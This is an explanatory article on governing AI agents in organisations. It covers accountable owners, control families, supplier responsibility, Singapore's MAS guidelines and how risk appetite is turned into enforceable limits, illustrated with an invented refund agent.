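# Governance of AI agents in organisations: accountability, risk appetite, operating models and the upkeep of controls

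## What changes when an organisation's controls must cover AI agents

Governing AI agents in an organisation means deciding what they may do, naming the people accountable for them, and keeping the limits on them in force as staff, software and uses change. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots), that plans and takes actions through tools over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot can tell a customer how to claim a refund, while an agent can look up the order, check it against the returns policy and send the money. The organisation that puts an agent to use is its deployer, whether it built the agent or bought it. The deployer is responsible for most of the governing because it gives the agent access to real customers, records and bank accounts.

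Much of controlling AI agents is ordinary management. Firms have long limited what a junior clerk may sign for, and auditors have long checked whether those limits were followed. An organisation that already does this well starts well ahead. But some of these practices rely on people being slow, differing from one another and wanting to keep their jobs. None of this holds for agents, so a control that depends on it without saying so can look sound when written down but do very little in practice.

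Large firms are the first to face the problem of extending their controls to AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey for the consultancy McKinsey, conducted in May and June 2026. It had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and their answers were weighted by each country's share of world GDP. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

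These figures come from people describing their own employers, and such figures tend to run high. The ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office, found that about 35 percent of UK businesses with ten or more employees used any AI technology in June 2026, and contrasted this with a survey of senior executives that put the figure for UK firms at 71 percent. The ONS attributes part of the gap to executives taking a broad view of the whole firm. Readiness to govern agents seems to be lower than use of them, though the evidence is second-hand. According to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), only 26 percent of 501 senior leaders of US companies told Deloitte that their risk, security and governance arrangements were ready.

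### The parts of an agent

Definitions of an agent vary, but the parts are fairly standard. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts its list with the model, which interprets a request and works out the steps. Standing instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and what it must not do. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, so its output can change a database or move money. These parts operate within controls, such as access restrictions and requirements for human approval, and logging records what the agent did.

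These parts become an agent when they run in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and repeating. Software called the harness runs the loop, turning the model's text into actions and feeding the outcomes back to the model. If a search under a customer's name finds no order, the agent can try the email address instead. Firms want agents for this flexibility, but it also means nobody can list in advance everything an agent will do.

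The list of parts helps anyone designing controls see where a control can sit. An instruction that forbids payments above $200 works only as long as the model follows it, and language models do not always follow instructions. Reid and colleagues note that models lose track of a task over long stretches of text and react to small changes in wording. A payment system that rejects anything above $200 does not depend on the model. IMDA makes the same distinction in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run through chat applications. It recommends enforcing human approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

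### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space and its autonomy are separate properties, though people often treat them as one when they call an agent "powerful" or "autonomous". Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take. Its tools, and its permissions on them, set that range. Autonomy is how far the agent decides how to reach its goal without human approval. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other, as IMDA shows with four versions of a software engineering agent.

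| | Less autonomy | More autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller action-space | Sees lists of files; needs approval to read a particular file; cannot edit files or use the web | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot edit files or reach outside systems |
| Larger action-space | Browses the web and edits files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and puts fixes live on its own |

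The two properties also affect risk differently. In IMDA's scheme for assessing a proposed use, the scope of an agent's actions and how easily they can be reversed affect how much harm a mistake would do, while autonomy affects how likely a mistake is. A deployer worried about an agent can therefore restrict what it is permitted to do, reduce its autonomy, or both. Removing a permission is more dependable because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention, whereas the safety of the agent in the lower left cell depends on how carefully a person checks each step before approving it.

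Some agents work a computer directly, clicking and typing in a browser as an employee would. IMDA points out that this considerably widens the range of actions they can take, because they no longer rely on specifically defined tools. The practical limit is then what the agent's login account can access.

### An invented example: the refund agent

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an agent to handle 20,000 refund requests a month. The agent itself pays the 19,000 requests that are at or below a $200 cap. These average $40, for a total of $760,000 a month. The agent passes the other 1,000, which are above the cap, to a member of staff for approval. Its action-space is fairly small (it reads orders and sends refunds), and its autonomy is high up to the cap and low above it.

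Even an agent this modest can go wrong in each of the five ways IMDA lists. It can pay the wrong amount (an erroneous action) or pay a $900 claim without passing it on (an unauthorised one). It can pay customers who write fluently in full and others only in part, show one customer another's address, or send the payment system so many repeated requests that it stops responding.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, told IMDA that it divides its internal IT tickets between an AI agent and its engineers. The agent resolves 60 percent of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the last 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos is describing its own product, so the case is better evidence of how a firm can divide the work than of how well that division works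 in practice.

### The basic terms and how they connect

Risk appetite is the kind and amount of risk an organisation chooses to take to pursue its aims. The invented retailer accepts some mistaken refunds so that it can issue refunds quickly, but it does not accept an agent that leaks card details. Risk tolerance is the limit at which the retailer must reduce or stop the activity.

Risk appetite is too vague to put into software, so somebody has to derive limits from it. A limit is a measurable value attached to an agent, such as the $200 cap on payments made without a person's approval. A control is a measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful, and controls enforce limits. For example, the payment system enforces the cap by refusing to send $201 unless a person approves it. Organisations sometimes write a limit into a policy document without a control to enforce it, and may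 not notice for a while.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after controls are applied, and the refund agent still has a good deal of it. No person sees the 19,000 smaller payments before they go out, and a customer who wants $390 back without human review could try two claims of $195. The cap also limits the size of each payment but not the total, so 19,000 payments at the full $200 would come to $3.8 million a month, five times the usual bill, without breaching the cap. The retailer may be willing to accept this risk, but a person has to have made that decision.

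That person should normally be the agent's accountable owner, or someone to whom the owner reports. The accountable owner is the named person who must answer for the agent's actions and has the authority to change or stop it. The owner needs this authority because someone who cannot switch an agent off is not much use as a safeguard, even if they take the blame for what it does.

Assurance means checking that controls work as intended, and where possible someone other than the operator should do it. Senior management sets the risk appetite, limits express it in numbers, controls enforce the limits, and the owner is accountable for both the limits and the controls. Assurance results go back to senior management, which may then tighten or loosen the appetite. If the reports stop, senior management will go on assuming that a cap is in place, even though an engineer may have raised it months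 ago to clear a backlog.

Controls fall roughly into three families. Governance controls set out who makes decisions and who is accountable for them, such as a rule that only the finance director may raise the cap. Process controls are steps in the work around the agent, such as testing a new version before it goes live or having a person approve the 1,000 large refunds. Agent controls are technical measures on the agent itself or its access, such as the enforced cap or the lack of permission to edit orders. The families depend on each other. For example, the enforced cap gives little protection if anyone in the engineering team can change it.

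### What carries over from governing people

Least permission, the rule that a worker gets only the access the job requires, applies to agents almost unchanged. It is arguably easier to apply to an agent than to an employee, because a refund agent with no tool for editing orders has no direct way to edit one, whereas an employee denied access to a system may complain or borrow a colleague's password. IMDA advises against one "all-powerful" agent and prefers several, each with narrow and clearly defined rules.

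Separation of duties, which means that no single party can both start and complete a sensitive transaction, also applies to AI agents. However, a second agent that checks the first is not independent in the way a second clerk is, because if both run on the same model, they may well miss the same errors. Giving agents opposing jobs can still be useful. IMDA's list of multi-agent system failures includes a case in which a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue protection agent blocks those above a threshold. That conflict might instead be considered a working control, provided a person has decided which agent prevails.

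Audit trails still work for AI agents, and can be fuller than those for staff because software can log every step. The log has to show which agent acted, so IMDA recommends that agents have their own identities and credentials. If the refund agent logs in with a supervisor's account, an investigator cannot tell afterwards which of them took an action.

Supplier checks apply to a third-party AI agent as they would to an outsourced call centre. The deployer asks what the supplier can see, how it handles data and what it will disclose when something breaks. IMDA treats the use of an outside party's agent as a separate risk factor, because the deployer may have limited visibility into the agent and control over it.

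### Where the comparison with people fails

The plainest difference is speed. Supervision of staff assumes that mistakes build up slowly enough for somebody to notice. Suppose the refund agent develops a fault at six on a Friday evening and nobody checks it until nine on Monday morning. At a steady rate, it sends about 1,660 refunds in those 63 hours, worth roughly $66,500. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for oversight to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Reid and colleagues cite a similar finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries, that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when an agent fails. Having a person approve every action does not help much at this volume, because reviewers tire and start approving actions without checking them properly. For fast agents, organisations have to rely more on controls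 that act before the payment or stop the agent automatically.

Copies of an agent are also more likely than people to share a mistake. Forty refund clerks will each read the returns policy a little differently. Some will be wrong, but in different ways, and a colleague may notice. Forty copies of an agent run on one model with one set of instructions. If those instructions don't make clear whether a 30-day window opens at purchase or at delivery, every copy is liable to lean the same way. The flaw may not appear every time, because language models do not behave consistently across repeated trials, and this makes it harder to find than a broken rule in ordinary software. If it affects one payment in twenty, a reviewer who samples ten payments at random has about a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, while the retailer sends out some 950 faulty refunds a month. However, one correction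 can reach every copy at once.

Much of an organisation's control over staff also depends on consequences. Employees mostly keep to the expenses policy because they could lose their jobs, and the organisation may never have needed any other way to enforce it. The deployer can switch an agent off, but the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it because it has no wage or reputation to lose, and a warning in its instructions is just more text for the model to process. Deterrence still works on the people around the agent, which is a large part of the reason to name an owner. Singapore's digital ministry stressed that "humans are ultimately accountable" when it launched the IMDA framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Any rule that staff have obeyed only because they fear dismissal needs a technical replacement before an agent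 takes over the task.

Finally, an agent can change without any action by the organisation that deploys it. If the organisation rents the model from a supplier, the supplier may alter or replace it, so that the agent keeps its name but no longer behaves like the one that passed the tests. Such a change can be harder to notice than the replacement of a whole staff.

### How a working control stops working

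A control that works at launch can fail later without anyone attacking it or deciding to remove it. The common causes are ordinary, and they are much the same for the refund agent as anywhere else.

- Permissions accumulate. The retailer lets the agent edit delivery addresses for a Christmas project, the project ends, and nobody takes the permission away.
- Exceptions become permanent. A manager raises the cap to $500 for one week after a product recall, and in March it is still $500.
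- Reviewers stop looking. After several hundred sound proposals in a row, the person approving large refunds begins to approve on sight. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants.
- The agent changes. New instructions, a new tool or a new model arrives, and the test results on file describe a system that no longer exists.
- The owner leaves. The register still shows her name, her successor has never heard of the agent, and the alerts go to a mailbox that no one opens.

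The last of these gets worse as agents multiply. IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for the growth of agents across an organisation without central management. A firm with one refund agent will probably notice that the agent's owner has gone, but a firm with 300 agents and no reliable list of them may not find out until a customer tells it.

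## Deciding who is answerable for each agent

The simplest way to prevent ownerless agents is to require a named person to accept responsibility for each one before it starts work. But naming someone does little unless that person can change the agent, hears about its mistakes and has time to deal with them.

### Naming the owners

Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails that restrict it. At the invented retailer, the product manager for customer service software is the refund agent's accountable owner. The head of customer service owns the refund process, and the finance director owns the $200 cap.

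The retailer splits these roles because they call for different decisions. Suppose the agent turns down customers whose parcels arrived late, because the returns policy's 30-day window is unclear. The product manager should not decide what the policy means, but if nobody owns the process, she will probably do so anyway by adding a line to the agent's instructions. Someone other than the product manager should set the cap, because she looks good when the agent clears more requests without help and so has a motive to raise it. A small firm can give the agent and the process to one person and still keep the cap with somebody else.

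Each owner needs authority, information and time to act. The product manager has that authority if she can stop the agent without asking another team or waiting for a director's consent. If she or a deputy can stop it within two hours, a fault that begins on a Friday evening costs the retailer about $2,100, compared with $66,500 if it runs until Monday morning. She also needs to know that a false alarm won't count against her, or she will hesitate to stop the agent.

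An agent's owner needs complaints, payment totals and notices of changes to the model to reach her directly, in a form she can read quickly. She also needs time, which firms most often forget. If each agent needs one hour of its owner's attention a week, a firm with 300 agents needs 300 hours a week, or about eight people working full time. A firm that adds this work to existing jobs without removing anything will mostly have owners who sign for their agents but lack the time to oversee them.

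The record of the assignment should name the owner and a deputy, and give the date the owner accepted and the decisions each person may take alone. A job title is not enough, because the post may be vacant. Some firms will soon have a regulatory reason to keep such a record. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, expects financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems that includes the humans accountable for them.

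Reassignment works best when it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do it. The personnel department already closes a leaver's email account and collects her laptop, and on the same day it can check the inventory for agents listed under her name. Responsibility for them then passes to her manager until a successor accepts it. If nobody has accepted responsibility for an agent after, say, ten working days, the firm suspends it. The threat of suspension gives the manager a strong reason to find a successor, though it may seem harsh for an agent that handles 19,000 payments a month. The same check should follow a reorganisation, when people keep their jobs but lose authority over the systems listed under their names.

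### What each part of the organisation decides

Many large firms, especially banks, divide risk work into three lines. The people who run an activity own its risks, a separate risk function sets and checks the rules, and internal audit examines whether both are doing their jobs. *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*, a February 2026 white paper from the consultancy IBM Promontory, applies this arrangement to agents. It mainly argues that agents require more explicit, continuous and disciplined use of the existing system of governance, not a new one.

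Suppose the retailer wants the refund agent to also handle exchanges, which means letting it edit orders. The steps below use IMDA's illustration of duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and add the roles of the risk function and internal audit.

1. The head of customer service decides whether to propose the change and what it is for.
2. The product team decides which tools the agent gets, how to test it and whether to release it in phases. The product manager confirms the intended use, the known limitations and the residual risk in writing.
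3. The security team decides the minimum protections, and attacks the agent itself to find weaknesses before outsiders do.
4. The risk function decides how serious the risk is, on the same scale it uses for every other agent, and challenges the product manager's account of it.
5. Executives decide whether the firm permits this use and what data the agent may reach. They also settle any disagreement between the product manager and the risk function.
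6. The board decides how much risk of this kind the retailer will take at all. It looks at a single agent only when the proposal goes beyond that.
7. Staff who work with the agent decide whether to rely on its output in a given case, and they report faults promptly.
8. Internal audit decides for itself what to examine and when, and tells the board whether the controls worked.

The product manager's written confirmation matters most. IBM Promontory treats it as a way to keep responsibility with the people who run the agent, while the risk function only challenges them. If the risk function signs off the agent as a joint owner, its staff will find it awkward to criticise the agent six months later, and the product manager can say that the risk function approved it.

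The security team is harder to classify because it may both write the minimum standard, which is checking other people's work, and build an agent's access controls, which is running part of the agent. A firm can let one department do both, provided different people do them for any given agent. The risk function has a similar problem when it uses agents for its own work, such as summarising regulations or looking for early signs of trouble. IBM Promontory calls this a structural tension, since the function then relies on the kind of system it has to challenge. The sensible answer is for the risk function to name an owner for its own agent, as any other department would, and for someone outside the function to challenge it.

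The three lines clarify who decides but do less to ensure that decisions are made quickly. IBM Promontory points out that most supervisory frameworks assume a model stays the same between reviews, whereas an agent's behaviour can change while it runs. An annual review could leave the new order-editing permission unexamined for up to a year, so the product manager and the risk function need to agree in advance which events trigger an earlier review.

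### How PwC Singapore divides the work

PwC Singapore uses a small version of this arrangement for a system that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. According to IMDA, a user specifies the sections needed, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, use standard templates, retrieve and combine source material, and produce a draft in seconds. The agents can retrieve more material or restructure the draft if necessary.

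PwC Singapore splits responsibility four ways. The use case owner confirms that the system meets a business need and suits its purpose, and remains accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight. The technology risk management team helps assess risk, security and compliance, and advises on controls over tools, models, access rights and data sources. The AI Factory, an in-house development group, designs and maintains the system, including its instructions and guardrails. The people who use the system's drafts check them for accuracy, completeness and consistency with established methods before anyone relies on them.

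The AI Factory also watches for changes to the underlying models and manages updates through PwC's standard change procedure instead of leaving them to users. This is a good choice because the person reading a draft has no practical way of knowing that the model behind it has changed, so she could not meaningfully be held responsible for noticing.

A firm that copied this arrangement for a riskier agent would have reason to worry that the AI Factory both builds the guardrails and monitors the system, and that the risk team supports and advises but has no stated power to stop anything. The arrangement is probably adequate for PwC Singapore, because a specialist checks every draft before use and a bad paragraph only has to be rewritten. The refund agent, however, sends 19,000 payments a month that no specialist sees. The retailer therefore needs someone other than the builders to monitor the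 payments, and a risk function that can at least take an objection to the executives before launch.

### One executive, a committee or many owners

If one senior executive answers for every agent, she is easy to find and has the authority to stop an agent that is making money for a powerful colleague. But she can't know 300 agents well, so she will approve what her staff put in front of her and learn how an agent works only after something goes wrong. When she leaves, every agent loses its owner at once.

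A committee brings together legal, security, finance and customer service knowledge, and tends to treat similar proposals alike. But it is hard to hold a committee answerable for an agent, because each member can say that the others agreed. A committee that meets once a month also can't stop an agent between meetings, and the refund agent may send another 19,000 payments before the next one.

Owners in each business unit know the work and can act within minutes. But they usually benefit when the agent does more, so they may underestimate its risks. Standards also diverge between units, which IBM Promontory sees as a particular danger in large, decentralised organisations. Two units may deploy the same agent with different limits and never compare those limits. An agent that works across several units can end up with no owner, because each unit assumes another owns it.

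Financial institutions in Singapore don't necessarily need a new committee to oversee AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* quotes MAS, the regulator, as allowing them to use existing governance structures where these give adequate oversight and coordination. In its response to the draft guidelines, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, had asked that firms create new structures only where absolutely necessary. Its members would bear the cost of any new committee, but the request is still reasonable, because a new committee can delay decisions without adding anyone who understands agents. However, an existing risk committee that discusses AI only briefly at the end of a full agenda would struggle to provide adequate oversight.

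Most firms would probably do best to combine three roles. The main one is the owner in the business unit, who answers for the agent. One executive answers for the arrangement as a whole, including whether every agent has an owner, and a committee (ideally an existing one) handles disputes and unusually risky proposals. This keeps the executive's job manageable, because she needs to know which agents lack an owner and which owners are overloaded, but not how each agent works.

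### How accountability gets lost

A firm can make all these assignments and still be unable to say who was responsible for a particular act. The most basic cause is a shared login. Giving the agent its own identity solves only part of the problem, because the firm must also know who answers for that agent. IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Only the human user is fully satisfactory, because a department may be unreachable outside working hours and a supervising agent needs an owner of its own. An agent tied to a department or another agent should therefore still be traceable to a person.

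Responsibility is harder to trace when an agent serves several people. Suppose four store managers share an assistant that can issue goodwill payments, and one of them asks it to send $150 to a friend. If the log records only that the assistant paid, the retailer can't tell which manager made the request. IMDA notes that current authentication systems are generally designed for a single individual, and work poorly for agents that act for people with different permissions or create other agents to do part of their work. For now, it advises recording whether the agent acted independently or for a specified user each time. It also advises that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves, since a junior employee could otherwise use the assistant to do things she isn't authorised to do.

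When several agents act in a chain, even a complete log may not show who is at fault. Reid and colleagues use the term "attribution" for working out which agents and people caused an outcome, and warn that some outcomes have no single fault to find. For example, a support agent promises a refund, a fraud-checking agent passes the claim because the support agent has accepted it, and a payment agent pays because the fraud check passed. Each agent did roughly what its owner intended, but the fault lies in how the agents fit together. The owner of the refund process should answer for that, which is another reason to have one.

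Agents' instructions can also obscure who is responsible. In ordinary software, an approval system enforces a firm's rules and somebody maintains them. A rule that an employee types into an agent's instructions, such as when to pass a claim to a supervisor, may have no owner, no history of changes, no test record and no link to official policy. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, call this burden "rule debt", because the firm must eventually find, test and reconcile all these rules. Meanwhile, the firm remains responsible for every decision made under them. A simple remedy is to treat a change to an agent's instructions as a change to policy, which needs the process owner's agreement.

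Finally, an organisation can blame a person who had little power to prevent the failure. Suppose one reviewer handles the 1,000 refunds above $200, or 50 a day over 20 working days. She sees the amount and the agent's one-line summary but not the customer's history, and her manager complains when the queue grows. She approves a fraudulent $900 claim. Her name is in the log, so the investigators conclude that a human approved the payment and look no further. IMDA's statement that organisations "and the humans who oversee them" remain accountable could encourage this conclusion, although IMDA also wants deployers to check that oversight works.

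If reviewers answer for nothing, some will approve everything, and the firm will be paying for reviews that catch nothing. A reviewer should answer for a problem if she could have caught it with the authority, information and time she had. For example, she should answer for ignoring a customer's earlier false claims if they were on her screen, but if they weren't, the person who designed the review should answer for the mistake.

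### What a supplier can and cannot take on

Many deployers buy their agents. Reid and colleagues describe suppliers whose engineers work inside the customer's organisation to tailor an agent, so a firm can obtain one without its own technical staff. The supplier usually relies on a model developer, a platform provider and the makers of individual tools, and each of these parties can blame another when something breaks.

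Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish the place where work is done from the place where someone reviews it, signs it off and defends it afterwards. They argue that work can move to an outside company while responsibility stays with the firm. How much a firm can safely hand over depends on how hard the output is to check and whether responsibility for it can really be transferred. The retailer could buy a service that reads order numbers from photographed receipts, because it can check each number against its own records and hold the supplier to an error rate. Refusing a customer's refund is harder to hand over, because the customer will complain to the retailer, which has to explain the decision. Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to split such work, buying the parts that are easy to check and keeping the parts they must answer for. Their theory rests on illustrations, with no measurements yet, but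 it fits the refund case well.

A contract can set out who does what and who pays. IMDA suggests terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and advises deployers to ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. It also recommends technical features that make an outside agent easier to observe, such as access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool call. A sensible deployer would also ask the supplier to give advance notice of model changes and help with investigations. If the supplier won't agree, the deployer can choose another supplier, build its own agent or limit what it uses the agent for, for instance by denying it access to card details.

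*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide mainly for developers of large models, includes a principle for dividing the tasks. An organisation should take on the risk work for which it has enough information and capability to act usefully, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. For example, the model developer knows how it changed the model, and only the retailer knows what its returns policy is meant to achieve. The principle works less well for tasks such as watching for unusual payments, where the supplier and the retailer may each believe that the other is better placed to do the work. The contract has to name one of them for those tasks.

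The deployer owes a duty to the people the agent affects and can't pass it to anyone else. MAS applies this to Singapore's whole financial sector, where institutions remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver, whoever developed or operates it. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that they should obtain sufficient assurance from suppliers, assess whether the AI suits its intended use, and add their own controls where the assurance falls short. If they still can't bring the risk within their appetite, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

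Suspension is practical only if the firm can manage without the supplier. If a member of staff needs six minutes for each refund request, the retailer's 20,000 monthly requests take 2,000 hours, the work of about 13 people. A retailer that has let those people go may be unable in practice to leave the supplier, even if its contract allows it.

### How far the deployer's control reaches

A contract covers only the companies that signed it, but agents increasingly deal with agents belonging to others. Reid and colleagues sort these situations into three tiers by the least common governance that binds the agents involved.

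Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. If the refund agent works only with the retailer's own fraud-checking agent, the retailer can read both logs, change either agent and stop both. Failures still happen, but all of the causes are within the retailer's control.

Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. The retailer might sell through an online marketplace where its agent negotiates returns with the agents of independent sellers. The retailer can stop its own agent, but it has to persuade the marketplace to stop a seller's agent that submits false claims, and the seller may resist. Before the retailer joins, its owner should therefore know whom to contact at the marketplace, how fast they respond and which records they will share.

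Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may meet others whose owners nobody can identify. Reid and colleagues advise starting from distrust, and containing and verifying every interaction. The retailer can limit what its own agent accepts and pays, but it has no one to complain to about the other agent.

A firm chooses which tier to operate in, whatever its technical ability, so someone with the authority to refuse a move between tiers should decide on it explicitly. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, made such a decision about agents built into its suppliers' software. IMDA reports that MSD confines these agents to their own suppliers' systems by default, because actions that cross between platforms may not have been thoroughly tested. This is somewhat less convenient for MSD, but it limits the number of unfamiliar interactions.

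Some firms' agents may start dealing with unknown agents without the firms noticing. Reid and colleagues observe that consumers' own agents are beginning to use companies' customer services. If the retailer's customers send software to claim refunds on their behalf, its refund agent is already dealing with unknown agents, even if the retailer thinks of it as a purely internal system that happens to talk to customers. The refund agent's owner needs to know how often this happens.

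### Where the law places responsibility in late 2026

An agent can't be sued or fined, so legal responsibility for its acts has to fall on a company or a person. As of February 2026, IBM Promontory had found no major jurisdiction that regulated AI agents as a separate category. Regulators instead apply existing rules to what agents do. The European Union's AI Act covers all sectors. It doesn't use the word "agentic", but its human oversight and monitoring requirements for high-risk uses are directly relevant to agents. The United Kingdom, the United States and Canada rely more on sector regulators. A bank whose agent helps decide on loans therefore faces closer scrutiny than a shop whose agent sends refunds.

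The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The board and senior management must oversee AI effectively with clear accountabilities, review policies regularly and set up internal incident reporting. Together with the inventory of accountable people, these requirements mean a supervisor can ask who is answerable for a given system and expect the institution to name them.

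The duties take effect in stages. Digital Policy Alert lists 7 October 2027 for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the life cycle of AI systems. The expectations about suppliers fall in the later stage, according to Lianhe Zaobao. The duties also depend on how much harm a system could do. The Straits Times reports that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, as with proofreading emails. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

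MAS's guidelines describe what a regulator expects of a bank, while a customer who loses money because of an agent's mistake usually has to rely on the contract, consumer protection law or the law of negligence. These laws matter more to the invented retailer because it isn't a financial institution. Making someone inside the company answerable for an agent gives the retailer a person who can find out what happened and put it right before the dispute grows, but it doesn't change the retailer's obligations to customers.

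### Assignments for the refund agent

The table sets out the invented retailer's assignments. The real record would have a name beside each title.

| What needs an owner | Who answers | What that person can do alone | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Product manager, customer service software (accountable owner) | Stop the agent at any hour; remove a permission | On-call service manager |
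| The refund process | Head of customer service | Clarify the returns policy; send work back to staff | Deputy head of customer service |
| The $200 cap | Finance director | Raise or lower the cap | Financial controller, who may only lower it |
| The agent's login and access | Security lead | Cancel the login | On-call security engineer |
| Review of the 1,000 large refunds | Refunds team leader | Add reviewers; let the queue grow; demand more information on screen | Senior reviewer |
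| The supplier contract | Supplier manager | Demand logs and notice of changes; start the search for a replacement | Head of procurement |
| Challenge to the risk assessment | Head of risk | Take an objection to the chief executive | Senior risk analyst |
| Independent checking | Head of internal audit | Examine any record; report directly to the board | Audit manager |
| A complete list of owners | Chief operating officer | Suspend any agent without an owner | Chief financial officer |

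The finance director's deputy can lower the cap but not raise it, because lowering it by mistake only gives staff more work, while raising it by mistake could let the agent pay out money it shouldn't. For the same reason, several people can stop the agent, but they need the product manager's agreement to restart it.

Suppose the product manager resigns in November, just before the Christmas rush. On her last day, her manager takes over the agent, its alerts and its list of temporary exceptions, including its permission to edit delivery addresses, which she granted for the season. Her successor accepts the role eight working days later. Before signing, he should check that he can stop the agent by doing so once himself, at a quiet hour.

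## Setting risk appetite and turning it into limits

The finance director of the invented retailer owns the refund agent's $200 cap, but she needs a reason for it to be $200 rather than $100 or $500. Without one, she will find the cap hard to defend the first time it slows the business down. The board should decide how much the firm is prepared to lose to mistaken refunds, and she should base the cap on that amount.

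### Appetite, tolerance and limit

Much of this vocabulary comes from banking. In *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set out what it expects, mainly from firms large enough to endanger the whole financial system. The principles define risk appetite as the total level and types of risk that a firm is willing to take, within its capacity, to achieve its objectives. Capacity is the most risk the firm can take before running short of resources or breaking its obligations to regulators and customers. Limits divide the appetite into measurable amounts for each business line or type of risk.

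The retailer could lose $15,000 in a month without much trouble, so risk capacity hardly matters for the refund agent. It matters a great deal for a small firm whose agent can order from suppliers, because a weekend of bad orders could leave the firm unable to pay wages.

The term "tolerance" is used less consistently. The Financial Stability Board notes that authors give these words slightly different meanings, and for simplicity doesn't use "tolerance" at all. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, advises boards to approve a statement of both appetite and tolerance, as quoted in O'Reilly's *Risk Appetite*, a textbook chapter. COSO, an American body whose guidance many companies follow, treats tolerance as a range, according to the finance website Proformative (2015). For example, one production plan might deliver 100 to 110 units an hour with 99 percent certainty, and another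 75 to 300. A manager who is comfortable only with the first plan has a lower tolerance than one who would also accept the second.

Risk tolerance is the outer bound of acceptable risk. Having two numbers that lead to different actions matters more than what they are called. When losses exceed the appetite, somebody has to find out why and bring them down before they reach the tolerance. A firm with only one number tends either to stop the agent too often or to treat the number as advice.

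Norman Marks, who writes about risk management, calls risk appetite a flawed concept but accepts that many firms are required to use it. The concept deserves criticism when a firm says only "we have a low appetite for operational risk", because nobody could tell from that whether to raise the cap.

### From a board's sentence to a value in software

Suppose the retailer's board writes: "We accept occasional mistaken refunds so that customers get their money quickly. We do not accept the disclosure of payment card details." Turning these sentences into limits the payment system can enforce takes five steps.

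1. The board records what the firm gains from the risk and what it has assumed. The Financial Stability Board asks for both. Here the gain is faster refunds, and the assumption is 19,000 payments a month averaging $40.
2. The board attaches amounts. It sets an appetite of $10,000 a month in mistaken refunds and a tolerance of $15,000.
3. Executives allocate those amounts. In a bank, the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer turn the board's statement into constraints for each business line. At the retailer, the finance director does this.
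4. Staff choose quantities that software can count when a payment goes out.
5. Engineers build the values into the payment system, and somebody tries to exceed each one to confirm that the system refuses.

The fourth step is the hardest. The payment system can't count mistaken refunds, because it would refuse any payment it could recognise as a mistake. The retailer learns of most mistakes days or weeks later, from complaints and stock checks. The limits therefore have to apply to things the system can measure, such as the size of a payment, the total over the past hour and the amount one customer has already received.

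The tolerance can still help to set the limits. The agent pays out about $1,060 in an average hour. Suppose the finance director limits it to $3,000 in any 60 minutes, which leaves room for busy periods, and the system alerts the product manager when the agent reaches the limit. She or her deputy can stop the agent within two hours, so a fault that made it pay false claims as fast as the limit allowed would cost about $6,000 between the alert and the stop. If ordinary mistakes cost $7,600 that month, the total would be $13,600. With an hourly limit of $5,000, the total would be $17,600, which is above the tolerance.

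A second limit caps payments made without a person's approval at $200 per customer in any 30 days, which catches a customer who splits a $390 claim into two of $195. Neither limit would catch a fault that sends payments to the wrong people at the normal rate, because the hourly total would look ordinary.

Some limits are lists of permitted actions instead of amounts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard way for a bank to describe what an agent may do. The description covers the agent's degree of autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. It is meant to be a claim that a test can prove false. For example, if the retailer states that the agent can't read card details, the claim fails if a tester finds that the agent's login can open them. It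 also fails if the control exists in the documents but not in the running system.

### What the refund agent's mistakes cost

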